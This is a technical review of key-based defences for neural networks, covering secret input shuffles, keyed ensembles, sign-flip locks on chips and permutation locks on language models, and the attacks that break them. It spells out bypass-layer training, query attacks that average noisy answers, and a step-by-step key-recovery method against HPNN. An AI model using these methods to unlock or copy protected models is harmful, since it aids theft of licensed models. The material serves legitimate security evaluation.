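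This result is much weaker than the 0% for shuffling, probably because of the form of the transformation. A linear layer can reproduce a shuffle exactly, but a single convolution can't reproduce 320 steps of training on each new picture, so it gives the classifier a different kind of input that happens to work. The bypass model therefore has different decision boundaries from the real model. Rusu and colleagues plotted both around five test pictures and found that the bypass model's boundaries were much smoother, and were sometimes closer to the picture than the real ones and sometimes further away.

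### What remains of LINAC's protection

With the bypass layer, the frozen classifier scored 95.35% on clean test pictures, two percentage points higher than with the correct key. LINAC therefore does not prevent anyone who has the training set from using the stolen network at full accuracy without learning the key.

PGD reduced the same combination to 0% robust accuracy. Rusu and colleagues conclude that the trained classifier adds no robustness of its own, and that the apparent robustness comes largely from LINAC hindering the attacks. They present the defence "without making any claims of robustness".

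However, the 0% is the result for the bypass model, and it doesn't prove that the correctly keyed model has an adversarial example near every picture. LINAC is lossy and may erase some small changes before they reach the classifier. When Rusu and colleagues made the reconstruction precise, with 100 passes and the colours from the last layer, clean accuracy rose to 96.91% and BPDA attacks succeeded. Some of the 35.32% may therefore be real robustness, and the rest may be pictures with adversarial examples that the attacks did not find.

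The true figure is probably lower than 35.32%. A picture that survived the bypass attack might still have failed against one of the other 23 models, and Rusu and colleagues do not report how many pictures survived all the attacks. They also trained only one bypass for LINAC. Using ten reconstruction models instead of one lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points, and using several bypass layers of different designs might also lower it.

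An attack with the correct key would help settle this. Rusu and colleagues don't report one, but they published the code, the trained weights and the key, so anyone could run it. The attacker would have to differentiate through 320 training steps or approximate them, which is laborious but possible.

No later paper appears to have taken this up. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 46 defence papers with runnable code and asked language models to break the defences automatically. LINAC is not among them. The agents cost less than four dollars per defence, so the gap is more likely due to lack of interest than to expense. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023), MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya cite LINAC as a way to harden keyed defences, but they test their own shuffling models with substitutes that use guessed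 keys. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), they acknowledge that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier block-wise defence, and they respond by also hiding some of the weights.

The nearest later evidence comes from *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025). Its classifiers also begin by fitting a small network to each picture, but they classify the fitted parameters instead of the hidden values. They have no key, and the attacker knows everything. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 8/256, accuracy was 91.5% under PGD through the whole fitting process. Shor and colleagues suggest that fitting removes the perturbation, because the small network learns the coarse shape of a picture first and never learns the fine noise. Accuracy fell to 9.2% when they used BPDA, and they attribute most of the earlier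 robustness to obfuscated gradients.

If that result holds, it suggests that LINAC with the correct key would also be much weaker than it looks. But the BPDA figures are odd. A working attack should usually gain from a larger limit while the model still classifies some images correctly, yet accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell only from 16.7% at a limit of 4/256 to 15.9% at 32/256. On MNIST, BPDA left 9.5% accuracy at 4/256, where AutoAttack had left 96.8%. Someone should repeat the experiment before drawing conclusions about LINAC from it.

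### Keys inside the network

Designers can also put the secret step inside the network instead of at the input. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) applies a keyed block-wise transformation to a network's hidden values, and reports 94.83% accuracy for authorised users and 9.94% for others. An attacker with the weights may still be able to bypass this step, because they can train a replacement for it at any layer, and a linear layer can imitate a shuffle of hidden values just as well as a shuffle of the input.

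*SpanKey*, which also acts on the hidden values, uses a different key for every batch of inputs. Yan first draws a secret set of basis vectors, $B$, and each key is a random combination of them. The valid keys fill a small subspace of all possible vectors, so a random vector almost certainly lies mostly outside it. The best version also adds a "reject" class to the classifier and trains the network to predict it whenever the key is wrong. On CIFAR-10, this network scored 90.3% with valid keys and 0% with wrong ones.

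Yan tested four ways to bypass the key, all on a small MNIST network whose keys combine eight basis vectors. In the first, the attacker knows the basis $B$ and searches for a good combination. A single random combination already gave 99.2% accuracy, and neither 300 guesses nor 300 gradient steps got beyond 99.3%, so the attacker doesn't need to search. Anyone who learns the basis can produce as many valid keys as they like, so the basis is the secret that has to be protected.

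The other three attackers have the weights but not the basis. The first runs the network without a key. The network rejected 99.2% of the pictures and labelled 0.9% correctly, although in another test without a key the same kind of network labelled 18.3% correctly. The second attacker removes the reject output and fine-tunes the network on a few labelled pictures. The third keeps only the network's first convolutional layer and trains a new classifier on its output. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the second and third attacks and of a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. For the third attack, it shows the better of two new classifiers.

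| Labelled pictures | Reject output removed, then fine-tuned | Cut after the first layer | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| 500 | 98.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| 5,000 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 96.9 |

Fifty labels, about five for each digit, were enough to remove the lock. The fine-tuning figures are for an attacker who retrained only the last layer, so the useful features must have survived in the stolen network. Yan treats this as the most serious threat and says that *SpanKey* can't withstand leaked weights combined with a little labelled data.

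The cut network did worse than one trained from scratch at every size, and Yan lists this attack as needing at least 500 labels. Yan attributes the poor performance to the key signal contaminating the features, but the comparison doesn't establish that. This attacker discards nearly all of the stolen network and keeps only its simplest features, so an unlocked network cut at the same point might do no better. Yan does not report that control. The attack is almost the reverse of PBA, which keeps the deep layers and replaces what comes before them.

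An attacker with the weights may not need even 50 labels. When the network rejects a picture, its other ten outputs still have scores, so the attacker can ignore the reject output and take the highest of the rest. Yan's accuracy figures count every rejection as an error, so they don't show how often that answer would be right. Retraining only the last layer succeeded, which suggests that the answer could be right quite often.

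A closer equivalent of PBA would keep all the weights frozen and use gradient descent on labelled pictures to find a vector that works as a key. The attacker would not need the basis, since any vector that gives a low loss would do. Yan does not report this attack or any test with adversarial examples, so it is unknown whether perturbations prepared on the fine-tuned copy would also fool the original model when it is given a valid key.

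## Query attacks on a working keyed model

In Rusu and colleagues' experiments, the thief who trained a bypass had the weights but never saw an answer from the correctly keyed model. A paying customer doesn't have the weights but can query that model, which is all the Square Attack requires. The provider's system applies the key to every picture, including altered ones, so the attacker doesn't need to know the key.

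### What "black-box" meant in 2020

AprilPyone and Kiya's October 2020 threat model does not cover this customer, because its black-box attacker sees outputs only under the attacker's own key. The attacks they ran under it included SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the scores of randomly altered copies of a picture, and NATTACK, which searches for a region around the picture where many points fool the model. Neither had much success.

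Later that year, *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) let the attacker see the real outputs. The table compares the two tests for shuffling in $4\times4$ blocks by attack success rate, in percent, on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

| Attack | Outputs under the attacker's key | Outputs under the correct key | Network without a key |
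|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 3.00 | 99.71 | 100.00 |
| NATTACK | 0.20 | 99.90 | 99.64 |
| Square Attack | – | 98.86 | 99.19 |

With the real outputs, the keyed network was as easy to fool as one without a key, even though NATTACK was allowed at most 30,000 queries per picture in the second test, down from 150,000. The Square Attack used 2,000 queries, fewer than it takes to estimate a single gradient by changing one input value at a time. Taran and colleagues' permutation of the whole picture did no better than block-wise shuffling, with attack success rates between 98.8% and 99.7%. Fast adversarial training, which had looked far worse than the keyed models in October, limited the Square Attack's success rate to 33.5%.

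The October figures therefore measure how far outputs under a wrong key can guide an attack, much like the tests of PGD with a guessed key. They don't measure what a customer can do.

The research group at Tokyo Metropolitan University has since acknowledged, in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024), that encrypted models resist white-box attacks as long as the keys stay secret but remain vulnerable to black-box attacks, which don't need a key. They tested a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. After training on shuffled CIFAR-10 pictures, its accuracy was 97.69% on clean ones. Accuracy stayed at or above 93.78% under the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack, run without the key, but fell to 0.43% under the black-box Square Attack.

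*SpanKey* uses "black-box" in yet another sense. Yan's "black-box query" test only checks that the model works with keys drawn from the known basis, and doesn't perturb any images.

### Voting among nine networks

To counter query attacks, AprilPyone and Kiya trained nine networks, each with its own shuffling key, that vote on the label. Eight of the networks use $2\times2$ blocks. The ninth, called the front-end model, uses $16\times16$ blocks, and it alone supplies the class probabilities that users see.

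This ensemble had 95.56% accuracy on clean pictures, slightly more than a single network without a key. The success rate was 0.82% for the Square Attack, 1.73% for NATTACK and 8.90% for SPSA. The attacks use the front-end model's scores, but they have to change the vote of all nine networks, and a change that fools the front-end model usually doesn't fool the others. The defense is weaker when the front-end model is more like the other networks. When all nine networks used $2\times2$ blocks, SPSA succeeded on 58.33% of pictures.

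The arrangement could give unreliable probabilities to honest users who need them. In the October tests, a network with $16\times16$ shuffling classified only 76.22% of clean images correctly. If the front-end model is about as accurate, its most probable class must differ from the final label on at least 19% of clean images. An attacker would then soon notice that the probabilities and the label come from different models.

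The attacker could then ignore the probabilities and use only the final label, for instance with the Boundary Attack. AprilPyone and Kiya do not report such a test. Nothing in the ensemble prevents this attack, but it would take more queries. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while the best attacks that use scores need dozens.

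Iijima and colleagues provide evidence that hiding the scores mattered more than having several keys. They averaged the outputs of four vision transformers with different keys and let the attacker see the averaged scores, which decided the label. The Square Attack reduced this ensemble's accuracy from 98.27% to 1.54%. The comparison with the 2020 work isn't exact, because the networks and the way of combining them differ.

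### Do attacks carry over between keys?

The voting ensemble depends on adversarial examples made for one key failing under another. Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, tested this with 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, using perturbations of up to 8/255. AutoAttack includes two automatic versions of PGD, and the table gives the success rate, in percent, of the stronger one.

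| Network used to prepare the attack | Target network | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, $4\times4$ | Same key | 100.00 |
| Shuffling, $4\times4$ | Shuffling, $4\times4$, different key | 25.84 |
| Shuffling, $4\times4$ | Shuffling, $16\times16$ | 6.58 |
| Shuffling, $4\times4$ | No key | 9.70 |
| No key | Shuffling, $4\times4$ | 99.29 |
| No key | Shuffling, $16\times16$ | 56.04 |
| No key | FFX encryption, $16\times16$ | 24.37 |

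Changing the key cuts the success rate from 100% to about a quarter, which supports the designers. But an attacker can instead prepare the attack on an ordinary network trained on unscrambled pictures. Adversarial examples made this way fooled the $4\times4$ shuffling network 99.29% of the time, without access to its weights or key and without any queries. Rusu and colleagues found the same pattern with LINAC, where surrogates with guessed keys produced weaker attacks than some classifiers with no key.

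Tanaka and colleagues don't explain why transfer works so much better in one direction. Perhaps an attack on an ordinary network produces broad patterns that survive a local shuffle, while an attack on a keyed network also exploits fine patterns inside each block, which a different key would scatter.

Image size probably matters too. Tanaka and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels a side before encrypting them, so each original pixel covers an area of about $7\times7$. A $4\times4$ block is smaller than that, and shuffling it mostly rearranges values that were nearly equal within each colour. This scrambles the image much less than the $4\times4$ shuffle that AprilPyone and Kiya applied to images of the original size in 2020. This difference may explain why transfer between keys succeeded 25.84% of the time here and only 5.07% of the time in their test.

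### Secret first layers on a shared network

Training a separate network for every key takes a lot of computation, particularly on ImageNet. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung and colleagues instead start from a public pre-trained network and retrain only its first and last layers on shuffled pictures. The first layer, the patch embedding, turns each square patch of the picture into a list of numbers. The last layer, the classifier head, turns the output of the earlier layers into class scores. Retraining takes one pass through the training set for each key. With several keys, the system picks one at random for each query and attaches the matching first and last layers.

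The key has a curious role here. The shuffled blocks are the same size as the patches, and the embedding is a linear layer. If $P$ is the shuffle and $E$ the embedding, then

$$E(Px)=(EP)x,$$

so a shuffle followed by the secret embedding is equivalent to a different embedding, $EP$, applied to the unshuffled picture. In this design, the secret is really the first and last layers, which the attacker doesn't have. The shuffle affects which layers the training arrives at, but the finished model is one that somebody could have built without any shuffling.

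With five keys, the model scored 71.55% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 80.15% for the original network. MaungMaung and colleagues attacked it with AutoAttack at 4/255. Adversarial examples prepared on the public network left 64.74% accuracy. Those prepared on a copy retrained with a guessed key were again weaker, leaving 70.05%. When the attacker trained several embeddings and averaged over them, the success rate rose from 8.46% with one embedding to 14.77% with five, the largest number tested.

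*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* studies a different setting, where every device gets its own key so that breaking one device doesn't help against the next. MaungMaung and colleagues retrained a whole vision transformer for each key, which took about 15 hours on four high-end graphics processors. With $4\times4$ blocks, the model's accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 83.40%. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, its accuracy was 78.76% under attacks prepared on the public network and 81.45% under attacks prepared with a guessed key.

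They also tried LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small additions to it, in this case 1.38 million parameters instead of 86.57 million. This took about 20 processor-hours. Attacks prepared on a LoRA model with a guessed key left 51.56% accuracy at $4\times4$, 7.62% at $8\times8$ and 0.73% at $16\times16$. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the LoRA version of the patch embedding doesn't fully capture the shuffle. The way the owner trains the model matters at least as much as changing the key, because two models with different keys can share nearly all their weaknesses, and attacks prepared on one can then work on the other.

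Neither paper tests a query attack on the keyed model itself. The first describes a provider whose online service is open to possibly hostile users, but the attackers in its experiments prepare every picture on their own surrogates and never use the service to improve the pictures. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, which here queried only the surrogate. With a single key, the model's outputs are as fixed and informative as those of the 2020 model that the Square Attack fooled 98.86% of the time, and there is no obvious reason to expect a different result.

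### Choosing networks at random

The latest design in this line again targets query attacks. *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) first described it, and the 2024 paper extends the tests. The provider trains $N$ vision transformers with different shuffling keys. For each query, the system runs all of them, picks at least three of the $N$ outputs at random, and returns their average. The same picture can therefore get different scores on repeated queries.

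On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, an ensemble of four networks with random choice had an accuracy of 98.20% on clean images, 76.50% under the Square Attack and 76.29% under AutoAttack. Using five networks raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 79.85%. Without the random choice, the ensemble of four had an accuracy of 1.54% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, four networks with random choice had an accuracy of 79.75% on clean images and 66.33% under AutoAttack. Without the random choice, accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.37%.

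The Square Attack is less effective here because it decides which changes to keep by comparing scores, and the scores vary with the networks the system picks. Suppose the right class leads by 3.0 on average, but any single reading can fall between 2.6 and 3.4. The attacker happens to get 2.6 and records it as the best result so far. They then find a change that lowers the average lead by 0.1. Readings for the altered picture will fall between 2.5 and 3.3, so the attacker will probably see a number above 2.6 and discard a useful change. As the attack continues, the record becomes the luckiest reading so far, which is increasingly hard to beat.

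An attacker can counter this by sending each picture several times and averaging the answers. This is an old idea. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who repeats every probe and drops those that get inconsistent answers, which raised the effective attack rate by 16.7%. If single readings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $n$ readings has a standard deviation of

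$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With $\sigma=0.3$, the attacker needs 72 readings of each picture to bring this down to 0.05, half the improvement they are trying to detect. Having to average these readings slows the attack by a fixed factor but doesn't stop it.

Against an ensemble of four, the attacker can do much better than plain averaging, because there are only five possible selections: all four networks, or all but one. Let $s_i$ be the scores of network $i$, $A$ the average over all four, and $T_i$ the average without network $i$. Then

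$$A=\tfrac14(T_1+T_2+T_3+T_4)\quad\text{and}\quad s_i=4A-3T_i.$$

The first equation lets the attacker recognise which of the five answers is $A$, and the second gives them each network's separate scores. If the selections are equally likely, an attacker sees all five after about 11 queries on average. This assumes the system returns its scores with enough precision. The attacker would then face no noise, and would have more information than the Square Attack had when it broke the ensemble without random choice. An attack with 2,000 steps would need about 23,000 queries. An ensemble of five has 16 possible selections, which would take about 54 queries to collect.

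A provider who counts queries and blocks suspicious accounts could still benefit from making the attack 11 or 72 times longer. But Iijima and colleagues tested only the standard version of AutoAttack, don't state how many queries the Square Attack made, and don't report any attack that averages repeated answers. So 76.29% is an upper bound, and a fairly simple attack might lower it considerably.

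Randomness also helps attackers who can repeat a query. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If the model labels the picture correctly with probability $p$ each time, it gets all $N$ attempts right with probability $p^N$. For a picture that fools the ensemble under one of five equally likely selections, $p$ is 0.8, and the chance that the model labels it correctly ten times in a row is about 11%. A deterministic model gives the same answer every time, so repetition doesn't help the attacker.

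Lucas and colleagues conclude that defences meant to withstand attackers with full knowledge should avoid randomness where possible. They acknowledge earlier findings that randomness helps against query attacks, which is what Iijima and colleagues intend it for.

The leaked-key tests show how well the networks resist attack by themselves. When the attacker knew none of the four keys, accuracy under a gradient attack was 98.22%. It fell to 95.65% with one key known, 27.86% with two, and 0.26% with all four. An ensemble can therefore withstand the leak of one key, which is an advantage over a single keyed model. But random choice gave no protection against an attacker who had all the keys.

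### What later tests and adversarial training suggest

No independent group appears to have attacked these keyed ensembles in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence concerns randomised defences without keys. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) ran the Square Attack on ImageNet models with 2,500 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.05, or nearly 13/255. The attack reduced the accuracy of one of them, a Wide ResNet, to 1.6%. Adding a little random noise to every input image raised this to 46.4%, and doubling the noise raised it to 53.3%.

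Unkeyed noise also disrupts the Square Attack, so much of the jump from 1.54% to 76.50% in the tests of the random ensemble may come from the random choice rather than the keys. Iijima and colleagues don't report a control that uses a random ensemble of ordinary, unkeyed transformers under the same attack, which would show how much the keys contribute.

Fu and colleagues also tried three adaptive tactics. One reverses the direction of the search when it stalls, and the other two sometimes accept a worse picture. Reversal broke a deterministic defence that distorts the scores, cutting accuracy on another network from 79.9% to 17.5%, but against random noise none of the three did much better than the ordinary attack. None of them averages repeated answers. Dashtbani and colleagues, who randomise the scale of the scores, use averaging as their adaptive attack and report that their defence considerably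 increases the resources this attack needs.

The table lists the attacks run against each keyed design. Accuracies are in percent, and robust accuracy is accuracy under the strongest attack on the full test set. None of the papers includes the bypass attack. The voting ensemble predates that attack, but both 2023 papers by MaungMaung and colleagues cite the work that introduced it.

| Design | Data and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Queries under the correct keys | Networks run per picture |
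|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting ensemble, nine keys | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.56 | 86.97 | Yes, but only the front-end scores | 9 |
| Secret patch embeddings, five keys | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.55 | 64.74 | No | 1 |
| Fully retrained transformer, one key | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.40 | 78.76 | No | 1 |
| Random ensemble, five keys | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98.23 | 79.85 | Yes, without averaging | 5 |
| Random ensemble, four keys | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.75 | 66.33 | Yes, without averaging | 4 |

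Iijima and colleagues compared their ensembles with the leading adversarially trained models of early 2024, which had robust accuracies of 71.07% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet. The ensembles' lead on CIFAR-10 has since shrunk. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28%, one point below the ensemble of four and less than five points below the ensemble of five.

Even that lead depends on testing the two defenses against different attackers, as in the 2020 comparison with fast adversarial training. The ensembles were tested with their keys secret, and the gradient attacks had no effect on them, which left only the Square Attack. Against a customer who can only send queries, the adversarially trained model should keep at least the 75.28% accuracy it has under all four attacks together, and probably more. If the attacker knows everything about both defenses, the adversarially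 trained model still has 75.28% accuracy, while the ensemble of four has 0.26%.

The ensembles have higher clean accuracy, about 98% on CIFAR-10 compared with 93.6% for Bunzel's most robust model. Some of this advantage comes from starting with a transformer trained on millions of other pictures, which scores 99.03% without a key. Enlarging the pictures probably helps too, because a $16\times16$ block then covers little more than $2\times2$ original pixels, so the shuffle leaves most of a CIFAR-10 picture intact.

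## Recovering the key by querying a working device

The customers in those tests could query a keyed model but did not have its weights. Someone who downloads a model with a weight lock and buys a licensed chip has the locked weights and a working model to query, and can compare the two. In 2024, Li and colleagues used this comparison to attack HPNN, a lock by Chakraborty and colleagues in which each secret bit determines whether the chip reverses the sign of one neuron's sum. Their attack uses the scores the chip returns and needs no training data.

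### Reading one key bit

A ReLU neuron's output is flat on one side of zero and sloped on the other. The key bit determines which side is flat, but it doesn't move the zero, because a sum of zero stays zero when its sign changes. The attacker can therefore locate the zero using the downloaded file, then query the chip on either side to see which is flat.

Take a network that receives two pixels and has two hidden neurons. The file gives their sums, before any change of sign, as

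$$s_1=2x_1-x_2-1 \quad\text{and}\quad s_2=x_1-x_2+3.$$

The network's score is four times the first neuron's output plus the second neuron's output. To read the first neuron's key bit, the attacker takes three steps:

1. Find a picture where $s_1$ is zero. On the line from $(0,3)$ to $(4,3)$, $s_1$ rises from $-4$ to $4$, and repeated halving finds the zero, here at $(2,3)$. This takes no queries, because the attacker can compute $s_1$ from the file.
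2. Find a direction that changes $s_1$ but no other sum in the layer. Raising both pixels by $t$ changes $s_1$ by $2t-t=t$ and $s_2$ by $t-t=0$.
3. Query the chip at the zero and at a small step to either side.

The table shows the scores when the second neuron's key bit is 0.

| Picture | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Score if the first bit is 0 | Score if the first bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.9,\,2.9)$ | $-0.1$ | $2$ | $2.0$ | $2.4$ |
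| $(2,\,3)$ | $0$ | $2$ | $2.0$ | $2.0$ |
| $(2.1,\,3.1)$ | $0.1$ | $2$ | $2.4$ | $2.0$ |

The bit is 0 if the score changes on the upward step and 1 if it changes on the downward step. The attacker doesn't need to know the second neuron's bit, because if that bit were 1, every score would be 2 lower but the differences would be the same.

In deeper layers, a neuron's sum also depends on the signs in all the earlier layers, so the attacker starts with the first layer and works forwards. Close enough to any one picture, no earlier neuron crosses its own zero, and the layers up to the target act like a single matrix $\hat A$. To find the direction for step 2, the attacker solves

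$$\hat A v=e_j,$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 for the target neuron and a 0 for every other neuron in its layer.

For Li and colleagues' smallest network, recovering a 32-bit key took 156 queries, a 64-bit key 252 and a 128-bit key 444. These figures fit three queries per bit plus a fixed 60, which were presumably used to check the result.

### Bits that this method cannot read

Sometimes no suitable direction exists. If the example had a third neuron whose sum was just $x_1$, any change that raised $s_1$ and left $s_2$ alone would also raise the third sum, since two pixels can't control three sums separately. The same problem arises wherever a layer is wider than an earlier one. Inactive neurons make it worse because they pass nothing on. In a randomly initialised network, about half the neurons in a layer are inactive for any given picture. Of the four networks that Li and colleagues attacked,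 only the smallest narrows at every layer, from 784 inputs to 256 neurons and then 64, and the three-query method recovered every bit of its key.

For the other networks, they added a learned guess. The attacker replaces each unknown sign with an adjustable number between $-1$ and $1$ and collects the chip's outputs for random inputs. Gradient descent then adjusts only these numbers until the local copy's outputs are close to the chip's. If a number ends up positive, the key bit is 0, and if it ends up negative, the key bit is 1.

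Some of these guesses will be wrong, and one wrong sign can spoil the attack on every later layer. The attacker therefore checks each layer before moving on, using the zeros of the *next* layer's neurons. The positions of those zeros depend on the signs recovered so far, but not on the next layer's own key bits. For each neuron in the next layer, the attacker finds a zero in the local copy and queries the chip at several points around it. The chip's output should bend there if the recovered signs are right, but is unlikely to if they are wrong. The layer passes if the attacker finds bends for most of the neurons. After the last hidden layer there are no more zeros to check, so the attacker compares the local copy's outputs with the chip's directly.

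If a layer fails the check, the attacker flips the least certain bit and checks again. A bit whose adjustable number ended at 0.1 is less certain than one whose number ended at 0.9, so the attacker flips it earlier. If no single flip works, the attacker tries pairs, then larger sets.

Li and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with a correct key, but the proof assumes that the check is reliable and that the attacker can try every combination of bits in a layer. The number of combinations was manageable in their experiments because they spread the key evenly over the protected layers. For example, if 14 layers shared 196 bits equally, each would have 14 bits and at most 16,384 combinations. Putting the whole key in one layer would make the correction step much harder.

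### Twelve keys out of twelve

The full attack recovered every key bit in all 12 cases. The table compares this result with using only the learned guess on the whole network at once.

| Network and dataset | Key bits | Bits recovered by learning alone | Queries for the full attack | Time for the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 32 | 100.0% | 156 | 0.18 s |
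| | 64 | 93.8% | 252 | 0.25 s |
| | 128 | 87.6% | 444 | 0.35 s |
| LeNet, MNIST | 32 | 100.0% | 1,166 | 6.5 s |
| | 64 | 96.9% | 1,262 | 7.5 s |
| | 128 | 85.9% | 1,464 | 10.0 s |
| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 57.8% | 17,296 | 4.3 min |
| | 128 | 58.6% | 28,096 | 5.8 min |
| | 196 | 56.6% | 122,744 | 20.8 min |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 56.2% | 12,864 | 15.9 min |
| | 128 | 54.7% | 18,912 | 24.1 min |
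| | 196 | 54.6% | 95,808 | 111.8 min |

Learning alone was nearly useless on the two large networks, since guessing each bit at random would recover 50% of them. Testing only the learning step would have made HPNN look secure. On these networks, the full attack spent most of its time checking and correcting layers.

The ResNet keys were probably hard to learn because the network's outputs hardly depend on them, so gradient descent gets little information about the correct key. Even with wrong keys, the network scored about 95%.

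Li and colleagues say that a copy with high accuracy helps a pirate, while a copy with high key fidelity also makes adversarial attacks possible. The second claim seems too cautious for the ResNet, because an attacker could probably craft adversarial examples on a wrong-key copy before recovering a single bit of the key. This inference could be tested by running PGD on a wrong-key copy and sending the resulting examples to the chip.

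The key matters much more on the small fully connected network, which does no better than guessing with a wrong 128-bit key. The locked file therefore gives an attacker little help with adversarial examples until they recover the correct key. That took 444 queries, whereas AprilPyone and Kiya allowed the Square Attack 2,000 queries for each picture. Even the ResNet key that took the most queries needed only as many as the Square Attack would be allowed for 61 pictures. Once attackers have the key, they can compute exact gradients for any number of pictures without using the chip, so the lock no longer limits them to queries as intended.

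### Would other sign locks, or hiding the scores, help?

Li and colleagues argue that their attack also works on variants of HPNN that multiply a neuron's sum by a secret number instead of reversing its sign, alter a single weight or bias, or put the key in a convolutional or pooling layer. They explain how to adapt the attack to each variant, but all 12 experiments use sign flips. They conclude that separate key bits are insecure in ReLU networks and suggest building the key into the chip's computing units so that the bits depend on one another more.

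The owner could also program the chip to return only a label. In the small example, the score changes from 2.0 to 2.4, which would rarely change the label, so the three-query method wouldn't work as it stands. But research on copying networks without their weights suggests that this protection is limited. *Normal Alignment* (2026) recovers every neuron's sign from labels alone in polynomial time, using the direction in which the boundary between classes faces. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes a label-only attack that copied networks with four and six hidden layers. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs, but each hidden layer had only 16 neurons, and the attack still needed many queries. An attacker who already has the weights has an advantage, but nobody seems to have run a label-only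 attack on a locked network as large as the ResNet.

### LLA: secret shuffles in language models

All four researchers behind the 2024 attack, with two colleagues, designed a new lock for language models. In *LLA* (December 2025), Li and colleagues replace sign flips with secret permutations and put the whole key in one feedforward block, a part of the model that processes each token separately. Setting up the lock takes five steps:

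1. Run random inputs through the model and find the block's *outliers*, the few output values that are on average more than five times the mean size.
2. Rank the block's hidden neurons by how much they contribute to the outliers, and select between 256 and 8,192 of the highest-ranked.
3. Move the selected neurons to the front by reordering the weights.
4. Insert a rotation that mixes the selected neurons' values, so that each mixed value contains a share of every outlier.
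5. Change the next layer's weights so that they undo the rotation, but only if the mixed values arrive in a secret order. The order shuffles values within groups of 16, and only a chip with the key can produce it.

In the paper's notation, an ordinary block computes $\sigma(XW^{\mathrm{up}})W^{\mathrm{down}}$, where $X$ is the input, the two $W$s are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The locked block computes

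$$\sigma(XW^{\mathrm{up}}P)\,R\,K\,(K^{\top}R^{\top}P^{\top}W^{\mathrm{down}}).$$

$P$ is the reordering from step 3, $R$ is the rotation, and $K$ is the secret shuffle. Each matrix cancels with its transpose, so the correct key gives exactly the original output. The published file contains the product in the final brackets as one matrix, and the chip supplies $K$.

Language models are hard to damage with random changes, as HPNN's poor results on them showed, so LLA targets outliers, which are unusually large values. Li and colleagues cite a study of Llama-7B in which suppressing six outliers did more harm than deleting hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. But if only a few neurons matter, an attacker can switch neurons off one at a time to find them, then unscramble only those.

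*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* attacks a lock whose key can be tested one part at a time. The lock swaps pairs of columns in the model's weight matrices. The attacker tries both values of each key bit and keeps the one that makes the model slightly more accurate. Across 100 locked versions of the model, this recovered 85% of the key in a couple of minutes and brought accuracy to 93%, compared with 96% for the original.

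LLA's rotation is meant to prevent such piecemeal progress. Suppose four neurons have the values 12, 2, 4 and 0. Without a rotation, an attacker who gets the 12 into the right place has recovered most of what matters. A rotation of the kind LLA uses could mix these values into 9, −7, 5 and 3. The next layer recovers the 12 by adding all four with the right signs and halving the total: $(9+7+5+3)/2=12$. It recovers the other three the same way with different signs. If the chip swaps the first two mixed values, the next layer recovers −4, 2, −12 and 0, so a single mistake ruins both of the larger values. Some mistakes do less harm, such as swapping the last two mixed values, which gives 12, 0, 4 and 2 and preserves both larger values.

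Li and colleagues tested the design on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 100 random keys for each version. When they chose the neurons or the block without regard to outliers, wrong keys did little damage. Without the rotation, some wrong keys left the model performing fairly well because they happened to leave most of the critical neurons in place. With the full design, all 100 keys damaged the model badly.

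### How well LLA resisted key recovery

The strongest attack that Li and colleagues tried on LLA is a version of the learned guess. It replaces the secret shuffle with a matrix of adjustable numbers and trains them until the locked model's outputs resemble the working copy's. It then sets the largest number in each column to 1 and the rest to 0. They ran the attack three times in each setting and reported the best result.

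They also built a version of LLA with sign flips instead of shuffles. On Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B W, the attack recovered 100% of the sign-flip key under several settings. Against shuffles, its key fidelity (here, the share of neurons returned to their original positions) never exceeded 86% with 256 protected neurons or 38% with 8,192.

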